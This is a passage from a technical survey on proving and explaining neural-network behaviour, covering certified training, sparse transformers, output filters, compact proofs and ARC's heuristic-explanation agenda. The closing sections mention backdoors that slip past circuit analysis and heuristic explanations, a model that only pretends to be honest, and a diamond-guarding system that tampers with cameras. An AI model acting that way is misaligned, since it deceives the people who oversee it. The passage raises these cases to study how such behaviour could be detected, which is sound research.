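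Storing a network's knowledge in another format would not make it much more readable. A diagram of causes and effects with 175 billion unlabelled arrows is no easier to understand than 175 billion weights. Making the system small enough to read would remove most of its knowledge. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a system with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine for each word. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* concludes that a more readable alternative is probably impossible, and that the unreadability has little to do with deep learning.

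Shane Legg proved a theorem in 2006 that gives this view some support: any program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. This is because, for any predictor, one can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its prediction, producing a sequence the predictor never learns. But an AI system does not have to predict every possible sequence. Complexity here also means only the length of the shortest program, and length alone does not stop people from reading something, such as an encyclopaedia.

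One reply is that people could accept a world model they can't understand, as long as they could read the system's values. This requires separating the values from the world model, but in a language model the same weights hold knowledge and decision-making. Even if the two were separate, the values would have to refer to the world model. A goal about people would depend on the model's concept of people, which may differ from ours. A strange world model can also make a harmless goal dangerous. If a system's only goal is to make paperclips, its world model might imply that it is in a simulation whose operators will make paperclips if it does something terrible.

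A simple design may not be safe either. *Glass box learners want to be black box* suggests that even the simplest algorithms that eventually develop intelligence may have "inner optimization" problems, in which they develop internal processes with aims of their own. It still predicts that a deeper understanding of intelligence will lead to somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms.

Proving one property of a network requires the network to be simple only in the ways that matter for that property, so a network can be verified without being readable. Researchers have found several ways to build or train networks so that particular proofs are easy.

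### Training on a proved bound

ReLU(x) − x/2 and ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x) are the same function, but interval bounds prove the property from the earlier example only for the second. In ordinary training, the loss, which measures the network's errors, is the same for both forms because it depends only on the outputs. Certified training adds the bounds to the loss, which favours the second form.

For robustness, the ideal is to choose the weights that minimise

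the average over training examples (x, y) of max L(f(x + δ), y),

where y is the right label, L is the loss and the maximum is over all permitted changes δ to the input. Computing this maximum exactly is too hard, so trainers replace it. Adversarial training uses the worst change that some attack finds, which may be much less harmful than the worst possible one. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that this can mislead training. A network gets a low loss wherever the attack fails, even if a better attack would succeed, and researchers had already broken several defences trained this way with stronger attacks. Certified training uses a proved upper limit on the loss instead. Where the limit is loose, the loss is high, so training moves away from such networks.

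Suppose there are two labels, and that for all permitted changes to an image, interval bounds place the right label's score between 2 and 5 and the wrong label's between 1 and 4. Certified training computes the loss for the worst combination, in which the right label scores 2 and the wrong label scores 4. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the right label, this is about 2.13. The unchanged image, with scores of 3.5 and 2.5, has a loss of only 0.31. Once the worst-case loss falls below 0.69, the right label has the higher score even in the worst combination, and the network has a certificate for this image. Trainers usually minimise a weighted sum of the worst-case and ordinary losses, and the weights control how much ordinary accuracy they give up for provability. Because the worst-case loss is never lower than the true loss for any permitted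 change, training against it cannot produce a false certificate.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a digit classifier with one hidden layer in this way. It misclassified 4.2% of unchanged test images, and they proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The certificates needed almost no extra work, since training had already computed the bounds.

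### Why random weights make intervals explode

Later methods mostly train on interval bounds, which are quick to compute. But training on them from the start often failed, so researchers began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly. One earlier method took 2,000 passes through the training images, 900 of them for this warm-up. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced part of the difficulty to the initialisation, the random values given to the weights before training.

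After a linear layer, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU then halves the width on average, because the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. If each neuron has n inputs, a layer therefore multiplies the average width by

(n/2) × the average absolute value of a weight.

Ordinary initialisations keep the network's values from growing too much, but not the interval widths. When a neuron adds n terms with random signs, most of them cancel, so the typical sum grows only in proportion to √n. Weights of around 1/√n offset this growth. Widths are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and their sum grows in proportion to n. With weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, the average absolute value is 1/(2√n) and each layer multiplies the widths by √n/4. For 256 inputs this factor is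 4, so ten layers make the intervals about a million times wider. One layer in the experiments had 32,768 inputs and a factor of about 45.

Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute value of the weights is then 2/n, so the factor is exactly 1 and the intervals keep the same average width at any depth.

These weights are much smaller, so the values in the network shrink from layer to layer, by a factor of about nine per layer when each neuron has 256 inputs. With n inputs per neuron, the widths of the bounds grow relative to the values by about √(n/π) per layer. Making all the weights smaller cannot change this, because it shrinks both equally. The bounds of an untrained network are therefore still uninformative, but the new initialisation keeps the certified loss from starting out enormous, so that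 training can find weights that give tight bounds. Shi and colleagues also add batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard spread. They acknowledge that this may weaken the effect of the initialisation, but it did not cancel the effect in their experiments.

Certified training can also make neurons inactive for every permitted input. Such a neuron always outputs zero, so its interval has no width. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by switching neurons off, but if every neuron were off, the network's output would not depend on its input. Batch normalisation makes neurons less likely to be switched off, and Shi and colleagues add terms to the loss that balance active and inactive neurons. With all these changes, training took 160 passes through a standard set of small colour photographs, and 20 to 60 times less computation than the best earlier methods.

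### What certified training costs in accuracy

The resulting network had a proved error of 65.03% for changes of up to 8/255, so it was provably right on about 35% of the photographs. Guessing among the ten labels would get 10%. On a harder set, the network was provably right on less than 18%, even with changes of only 1/255. Konstantin Kaulen's more recent measurements on the first set show about the same share as before for changes of 8/255. Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of small photographs like these right, whereas his networks for the milder limit of 2/255 got only about 85%, so even that guarantee lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points.

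Better tuning can somewhat reduce this loss of ordinary accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared interval methods over their whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, instead of at one setting each. In most cases, this produced markedly better ordinary accuracy than published results, with comparable certified accuracy. But once tuned, three methods, including plain interval training, reached very similar trade-offs on one benchmark. The paper presents this as a sign that interval training has probably reached its limit there. Small improvements to the existing methods probably won't get past this limit, though a new idea might.

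None of these results is for a language model. Training on intervals takes only a few times as much computation as ordinary training, so computation is not the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that intervals become very loose in attention layers, so accuracy could fall much more than it does for image classifiers. There is also no agreed specification to train on, and robustness to small input changes is far from what people want from a chatbot.

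Even when a specification exists, the training loss may encode a different property from the one the verifier checks. Cordeiro and colleagues report such mismatches even for simple robustness properties. They want developers to write the specification once, in a language that software can translate into both the training loss and the verifier's input.

### Fewer undecided neurons

In 2018 Xiao and colleagues tried to train networks that are easier to check with verifiers that split the problem into cases. These verifiers only have to split undecided neurons, whose lower and upper input limits, l and u, have opposite signs. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each neuron, based on the product of l and u. The penalty is high for l = −2 and u = 2, where the product is −4, and low for l = 1 and u = 3, where the product is 3.

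Reducing the number of undecided neurons from 40 to 20 would cut the maximum number of cases from about 10¹² to about a million. If no neuron is undecided around an image, the network is a linear function there. The network as a whole is still non-linear, because a neuron can be active around one image and inactive around another. Shi and colleagues report that the penalty makes verification faster and tighter for networks trained against attacks, but later work found that it doesn't improve certified training.

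### Properties that hold by construction

A designer can also choose layers that guarantee a useful property, such as a limit on slope, whatever weights training produces. If the difference between two scores starts at m and can change by at most K for each unit the input moves, no movement shorter than m/K can reverse their order. For a whole network, K is at most the product of its layers' limits. A ReLU's slope is never more than 1, and a linear layer's limit is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs.

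In the two-pixel network, both the first layer and the final sum have a spectral norm of √2, so K = 2. Changing both pixels by ε moves the image by √2 × ε, so the score for "light" can fall by at most about 2.83ε. The image (0.8, 0.4) has a margin of 0.3 over the score for "dark", so the answer cannot change if ε is below 0.106. This bound is better than the crude interval limit of 0.075 but below the true limit of 0.15.

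The product can become very large in deep networks. If each of 20 layers can double distances, K is about a million. Designers can avoid this by limiting every layer's spectral norm to 1. A large enough gap between the top two scores then guarantees that small changes to the input cannot change the label, so certification requires no separate verifier.

Another design, which Shi and colleagues mention, replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance. The neuron compares its inputs with its weights and outputs the largest difference:

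max |xᵢ − wᵢ|.

If no input changes by more than ε, the output cannot change by more than ε. This holds for any number of such layers in sequence, so the label cannot change if its score leads every other score by more than 2ε. These networks still needed long training. A limit on slope also prevents a network from reacting sharply where it should, for example to the small mark that distinguishes one letter from another. Standard attention layers have no overall limit on slope because they multiply inputs by one another. They would need a different design or a guarantee that their inputs stay small.

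Monotonicity is even simpler to build in, and it is the best case for the engineers' rule. An insurer might want a risk score that never falls when the number of past accidents rises. Wurm showed that checking this for an arbitrary ReLU network is coNP-complete. But if no weight is negative, the score can never fall when an input rises, because neither the weighted sums nor the ReLUs can turn an increase into a decrease. This guarantee covers all inputs, takes no computation to prove, and survives retraining as long as the weights stay non-negative.

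The restriction excludes some networks that have the property. In the two-pixel network, the score for "light" never falls when either pixel gets brighter, but one of the weights is −1. No ReLU network with only non-negative weights can compute exactly the same score.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make language models easier to understand by restricting their weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can perform a given simple task. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predict text about equally well. The models depended on these circuits, since deleting one and leaving the rest of the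 model intact severely impaired performance on the task.

Individual weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. In a dense model, one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. In a sparse model, the zero weights need no explanation, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The dense model used for comparison, Pythia-70m, is tiny by current standards.

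A sparse model is less capable than a dense one of the same size. Larger sparse models recover some of the loss, but the OpenAI paper describes keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge. GPUs are also built to process full tables of numbers, so scattered zeros do little to speed them up. Researchers could instead train a sparse model together with an existing dense one, using "bridges" that translate between their internal values, and study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. But training only makes the two correspond on ordinary text, so the bridges could fail on a rare trigger.

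Finding a small circuit doesn't certify that a network is safe, because researchers find the circuit from examples of a task, and a backdoor could use connections that those examples never activate. Sparsity might still help with proofs. For random weights, interval widths grow relative to the network's values by a factor of about √(n/π) per layer, where n is the number of inputs per neuron. This factor is 9 with 256 inputs but only 1.6 with eight. Trained transformers may behave differently, and neither paper tried to verify a formal property of its models.

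### Systems composed of proven parts

Melo and colleagues, who used Rice's theorem to argue against checking arbitrary AI systems, propose building systems only from components that have the desired property, joined by operations that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. For instance, a network made of layers that always halt will also always halt. Similarly, if a classifier must output a probability, a final step can force every number into the range from 0 to 1, whatever the earlier layers compute.

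Their main proposal applies the same idea to alignment. A judge function examines each output of a network before anyone receives it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept, so the system can never return an output that the judge rejects. This works for any network that halts, whatever its weights. No verifier could prove that a large language model never gives any of the poison recipes on a fixed list, but a program that searches each reply for those recipes and withholds any reply that matches guarantees that the system never gives one. Guaranteed Safe AI relies on a similar check, with a world model to predict the effects of each action.

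The filter takes little work because it leaves the whole problem to the judge function. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main practical difficulty. The filter also has to intercept everything that leaves the system, including messages an agent sends while it is working.

Safety is also harder to preserve than halting when parts are combined. Separate safety proofs for a language model and for the program that runs its commands would not prove that the agent they form is safe. To make the agent's loop halt, Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

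In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest limiting systems to something like 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than 2^1,000,000. They call the smaller number tractable, but a computer that checked a trillion steps per second would need about 38,000 years to check that many. They also acknowledge that halting does not guarantee alignment. Language models already run with a token limit, so they largely meet the halting requirement, but this has not made them easy to verify.

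### Programs in place of networks

A more radical option is not to deploy the network at all. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using powerful networks only to discover knowledge and algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary programs with proofs. He compares this to the case of an expert who has invented a better way to steer a rocket. Instead of letting the expert steer, we would ask for the method as code, which others can verify. People can put only a modest part of what they know into code. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, so that systems close to superintelligence could put much of their knowledge into code.

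In what Tegmark calls vericoding, an AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program meets a person's specification. The proof checker needs only about 300 lines of code. He reports success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. On the easier task of proving that human-written programs are correct, AI's success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures don't measure how well AI can extract an algorithm from a trained network, because the programs came from specifications that people had written.

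Extraction would also need a specification, and some are much easier to write than others. Suppose someone extracts a program for adding whole numbers. Two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1, define addition completely, so one can prove that the program is right for all whole numbers, not just those in the training data. There are no such rules for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. An extracted program for that might be as long and obscure as the network, and nobody could state what one would have to prove to show that it is correct.

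Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a language model turn a specification into a program that sets every weight in a network. This makes the proof very short for their network that checks 16-digit card numbers. The network adds up a contribution from each digit, so only the running totals matter, and the proof has to cover 145 situations instead of 10¹⁶ inputs. It took about a tenth of a second. When the same architecture was trained in the ordinary way on about 10 million card numbers, it did no better than chance. But a trained network did learn to check completed Sudoku grids, with 100% accuracy in tests, so writing the weights isn't always necessary.

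The certificates caught mistakes that tests missed. Changing single weights made a network inexact in 567 cases. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of these, while the certificates detected all of them. A network that finds shortest paths had passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but its certificate showed that it fails once a distance exceeds 4,096.

A test of the method on new tasks used 30 specifications with random details, each given to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. Of the resulting networks, 25 were certified as exact at the first attempt. The other five, which calculate taxes, were wrong by at most 11 cents at every whole-dollar income tested. All 30 passed under a rule that allows errors of up to a dollar. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 23, or 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

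All of these tasks have exact rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have not certified a transformer, or any network for a task without exact rules. They note that an ordinary program is simpler than a network when someone needs only the rule. They see a use for written networks on hardware that runs only networks, and as exact parts of a larger model whose other parts are trained.

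## Proofs and explanations that use a network's inner workings

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. For the two-pixel network, anyone who knows the formula for the "light" score can settle a robustness question in one line. Ordinary verifiers, however, follow the same procedure for every network of a given design, whatever it has learned.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much knowledge of a network's inner workings helps in proving its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention layer, no ReLU neurons and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers aimed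 to prove a lower limit on this accuracy with less computation than running every input.

### How the networks find the largest number

In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight in the attention layer's average by about 3.4, so a 50 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as a 40. The network then copies whatever it attends to into its answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

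Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies, which use different parts of it. The table gives the average results for some of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check triples of numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without one trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with cruder approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

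The proof by triples relies on attention taking an average. For the input (12, 50, 7, 30), the 12 and the 7 might pull the average away from 50, but a mixture of the two cannot do more harm than the worse one alone. So if the network is right both when only 12s accompany the 50 and the final 30 and when only 7s do, it is also right on the mixture. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, which takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every input.

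The shorter proofs avoid going through all the triples by using another finding, that the weight a number gets depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. They can then treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

The trick in the table doubles the proved accuracy for about the same amount of work. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of y + (z − y), where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 10. For any given y, the second term averages 0.5 − y. The trick moves this average into the first term, so the two terms become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their separate minima add up to 0. Using the trick requires knowing which parts of the network vary with which numbers.

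Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof has to take from the network without explaining them. The proof that runs every input leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained, 64 scores for each input. The proof by triples leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Proofs that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to be shorter. Proofs of the same length gave tighter limits for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

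The same strategies work for longer lists. For 20 numbers, running the network on every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof by triples took less than two minutes and established an accuracy of 88.4%. But the networks were still tiny, and only the number of possible inputs had grown.

These proofs are about average behaviour. A network with a proved accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and one such input is enough for a backdoor.

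### Small errors that a proof has to add up

The proofs lose accuracy because a network never matches its explanation exactly, and a proof must allow for the worst effect of every difference. In these networks, the product of four weight matrices determines how much attention each number gets. The strongest pattern in that product, which gives larger numbers more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. A proof can keep that pattern and bound the effect of the rest.

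To save more work, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the four tables before multiplying them, which introduced small errors. The actual errors partly cancel, but the proof did not track their signs, so, as with interval widths, it had to allow for the most harmful combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy was too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up, and they name this as a key obstacle to using their method on larger networks.

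Later work ran into the same problem. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with 512 ReLU neurons that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them bound the approximation error without running the network on every input. For the network they studied most closely, they proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the relative errors, which were actually 3% to 5%. Rectangles that overshoot partly cancel those that undershoot, but Yip and colleagues knew no efficient way to calculate by how much.

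A failed proof can also reveal that an explanation is incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their explanation led to a proof that took about a third as long as running a network on every input. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed close to 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not work as they had described. An earlier explanation by other researchers guaranteed only 0% for every network, although experiments that altered the networks' internal values had not produced evidence against it. Wu and colleagues caution that a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how it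 was turned into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could generate them from a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes a network's activity in many layers at once as a combination of features. The proof tracks the gap between this description and the real activity. If the gap is at most ε before a layer, it is at most

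Kε + e

afterwards, where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference and e is the new error at that layer. As with the limits on slope for whole networks, the stretching multiplies from layer to layer. For a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the limits were informative within a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

Verifiers can also check an explanation directly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) combined an image classifier and a proposed circuit into one network and used α,β-CROWN to prove that the outputs of the two stay close throughout a region of inputs. Circuits found by sampling could stop matching the classifier after extremely small changes to the input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ran a similar check, one layer at a time, on tools for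 interpreting language models and found larger gaps in later layers.

### Why ARC gave up on proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof must account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose an image classifier has a neuron that detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, one would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless somebody finds one.

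It is often very hard to prove that something has no pattern. The digits of π look random, and nobody doubts that about a tenth are zeros, but a proof seems out of reach. ARC puts the Collatz conjecture in the same category.

In a heuristic explanation, we estimate a quantity by assuming there is no pattern, and revise the estimate whenever somebody points one out. Mathematicians already reason like this informally. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. This is the twin prime conjecture, and mathematicians regard such arguments as good evidence for it.

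The same reasoning also wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Accounting for this reduces the estimate for larger numbers to zero. ARC calls heuristic explanations "defeasible" because later discoveries like this can overturn them, whereas a correct proof stays correct. The reliability of a heuristic explanation therefore depends on how well people have searched for relevant patterns.

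ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the proof by triples, but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved limits were.

### Surprise accounting

If explanations need not be proofs, one needs another way to tell good ones from bad ones. ARC's proposal, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a behaviour still is once we have the explanation. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a side named in advance. The total is

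surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how much is still due to chance.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed into both its top half and its bottom half. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 settings of the inputs.

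1. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin flip. The total is 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR. Noticing this costs 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. At the eight inputs, a connection in one half has a NOT gate exactly when its counterpart in the other half does not. At the seven later pairs of connections, either both have one or neither does. Noticing this costs 15 bits, one for each pair. The two halves therefore start from opposite values. If the next pair of gates consists of an AND and an OR, their outputs are opposite too, but if both gates are of the same kind, their outputs agree as often as they differ. Since nobody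 has yet noticed a pattern in the gates, the correlation between the halves halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125 and leaves about 91.17 bits of surprise. With the 16 bits spent so far, the total is 107.17.
4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this costs 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now exactly the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, and so is the output of the final OR. Nothing surprising remains, and the total is 23 bits.

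The explanation in the last step is also a proof, but the ones in the second and third steps are not. The third step barely improves on the second, but the fourth would not work without the third. A search for explanations that kept only large improvements could therefore miss the best one.

One objection is that these bit counts depend on an arbitrary choice of what else the circuit could have been. The final OR takes 1 bit because AND was the only alternative. If each gate could have been any of the 16 possible gates with two inputs, noticing the final gate would take 4 bits and matching the seven pairs would take 28. The total would then be 47 bits, even though the circuit and the reason for its behaviour would be the same.

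ARC's answer is to compare the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then had to fix 15 positions for NOT gates, seven gates in the bottom half and the final gate. These are 23 choices between two options, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with a total below 23 bits. If there were 16 kinds of gate, the designer's choices would also have come to 47 bits, so the two totals would still match. This is a good answer for the circuit, but it is less clear how to count the selection in training, which does not consist of a list of choices like this one.

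### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's hopes for large networks depend on a broader claim called the no-coincidence principle. It holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation and that, in a suitable formal language, this explanation is not much longer than the statement of the fact. A network's behaviour on a precisely defined set of inputs is a mathematical fact, so if the principle is true, a striking regularity in that behaviour should have an explanation of manageable length.

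The evidence for the principle comes mostly from examples. ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a simple heuristic argument. The most awkward exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it. Treating the pairs of rows as unrelated even suggests that large tables like this should not exist, although a simple construction gives one for every power of 2. ARC has to hope that the conjecture is false or that somebody will find a simple reason for it.

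ARC has also proposed a precise version of the principle for circuits, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn every string of 3n bits into a different string of the same length. Suppose that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros would have one chance in 2ⁿ of producing such an output, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. For n = 10, that is 1,024 inputs, and the chance that none would do so is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property therefore seems to need a reason for it. The conjecture is that some fast checker accepts a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits.

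This requires less than a proof, because the checker may sometimes accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property. If NP = coNP, every circuit with the property has a short proof of it, so the conjecture is true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore settle a famous open problem by showing that NP and coNP differ. A proof of the conjecture would have to cover circuits deliberately scrambled to hide the reason for their behaviour. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, and finding it may still be extremely hard.

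### Explaining a network while it learns

ARC plans to find a mathematical explanation of the network during training. While one procedure adjusts the network's weights, another would adjust the explanation to reduce the total surprise. Software would then use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, or to detect when the network produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason, so no person would have to understand it.

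Critics doubt that this could work, partly because some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words often appeared together in its training data, so researchers explaining the model have to treat this as a brute fact. But if they may also treat it as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, they cannot use the explanation to tell an honest model from one that is pretending.

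The search could also take far more computation than training did. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program rewarded for finding deeper explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and run out of computing time before it found any deception. In 2025, ARC had no solution to this problem.

Explanations that refer to goals cause a further problem. People can explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees want it there, without knowing how it arrived. Similarly, if an AI system is assigned to guard a diamond, people can explain why the cameras keep showing the diamond by saying that a competent system is trying to make them show it. This explanation is equally true whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

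There is also little evidence that explanations of networks should start from assumptions about independence. Such explanations would have to account for things like the texture of a cat's fur, which is random in some ways and highly regular in others. ARC's researchers have reportedly given their full plan a 10–20% chance of success, while at least one critic who knows the plan well puts it near zero.

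ARC once expected to treat some facts as unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. By 2026, it no longer accepted any such brute facts about computation itself. It now says that one should be able to work out from a chess network's inner workings how much less often the network wins without its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

ARC also believes that it no longer needs to decide which facts deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation, about as large as the network, that would help answer any typical question about it. The explanation could leave out details that have no pattern, because the program that uses it could spend more computing time on them. The explanation for a random network could be empty, and ARC has begun testing its methods on random networks.

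The only facts accepted without explanation would be about the training data, and ARC wants these to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough, but the claim that a particular network always behaves well when asked is too complex, because stating it precisely means describing the whole network. This distinction is sensible, but ARC has put off testing it until it can explain networks whose tasks involve no real-world data. The new answers are easier to prove wrong than the old ones, which ARC regards as an advantage.

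A heuristic explanation can still be wrong without warning. If a network contains a backdoor that no efficient search can find, an explanation that treats the unexplained parts as random will miss it and the estimated risk will be too low. ARC expects that following the network through training would expose backdoors, because the explanation would then account for how each part arose. But a hospital or regulator that receives only the finished weights cannot trace the network's training. It would have to ask the developer for the explanation, and a dishonest developer could leave out the patterns that make the network look dangerous.

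## Estimating behaviour from the weights and their random initialisation

Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights is worthwhile only if the estimate is better than one obtained by running the network on random inputs. ARC has made this comparison its main test and has started with untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

### What clean trials can show

If n independent trials produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion trials without a failure. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within about 10% takes around 100 billion trials, because we need to see about 100 failures. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have a failure every ten days on average.

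The trials also have to come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 conversations about a particular piece of software, and one test conversation in a million is about it. The overall failure rate is then one in a billion. If the software becomes popular and comes up in one conversation in 100, the rate rises to one in 100,000, even though the model is the same.

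### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare failures so that developers can train against them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a scheme in which a detector C labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). A search looks for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as common as possible, while training changes M to make them as rare as possible. Both steps require estimating the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x, and sampling gives almost no information about this average once catastrophes are rare.

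Understanding how the network works could let us estimate the probability of rare behaviour with far fewer runs. Suppose C outputs 1 exactly when three independent conditions hold, each of which is true of one output in a million. All three then hold for one output in 10¹⁸. Estimating this rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three rates separately takes only about three million. However, we need to understand the network correctly to know that the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

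ARC conjectures that, with a good enough explanation of a network, one can always do at least as well as sampling. In its first formulation, every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, with which G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε:

1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
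2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.
3. G is mechanistic.

"Mechanistic" means roughly that G never assumes unexamined inputs resemble the examined ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to produce 1 as well. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove the conjecture in full.

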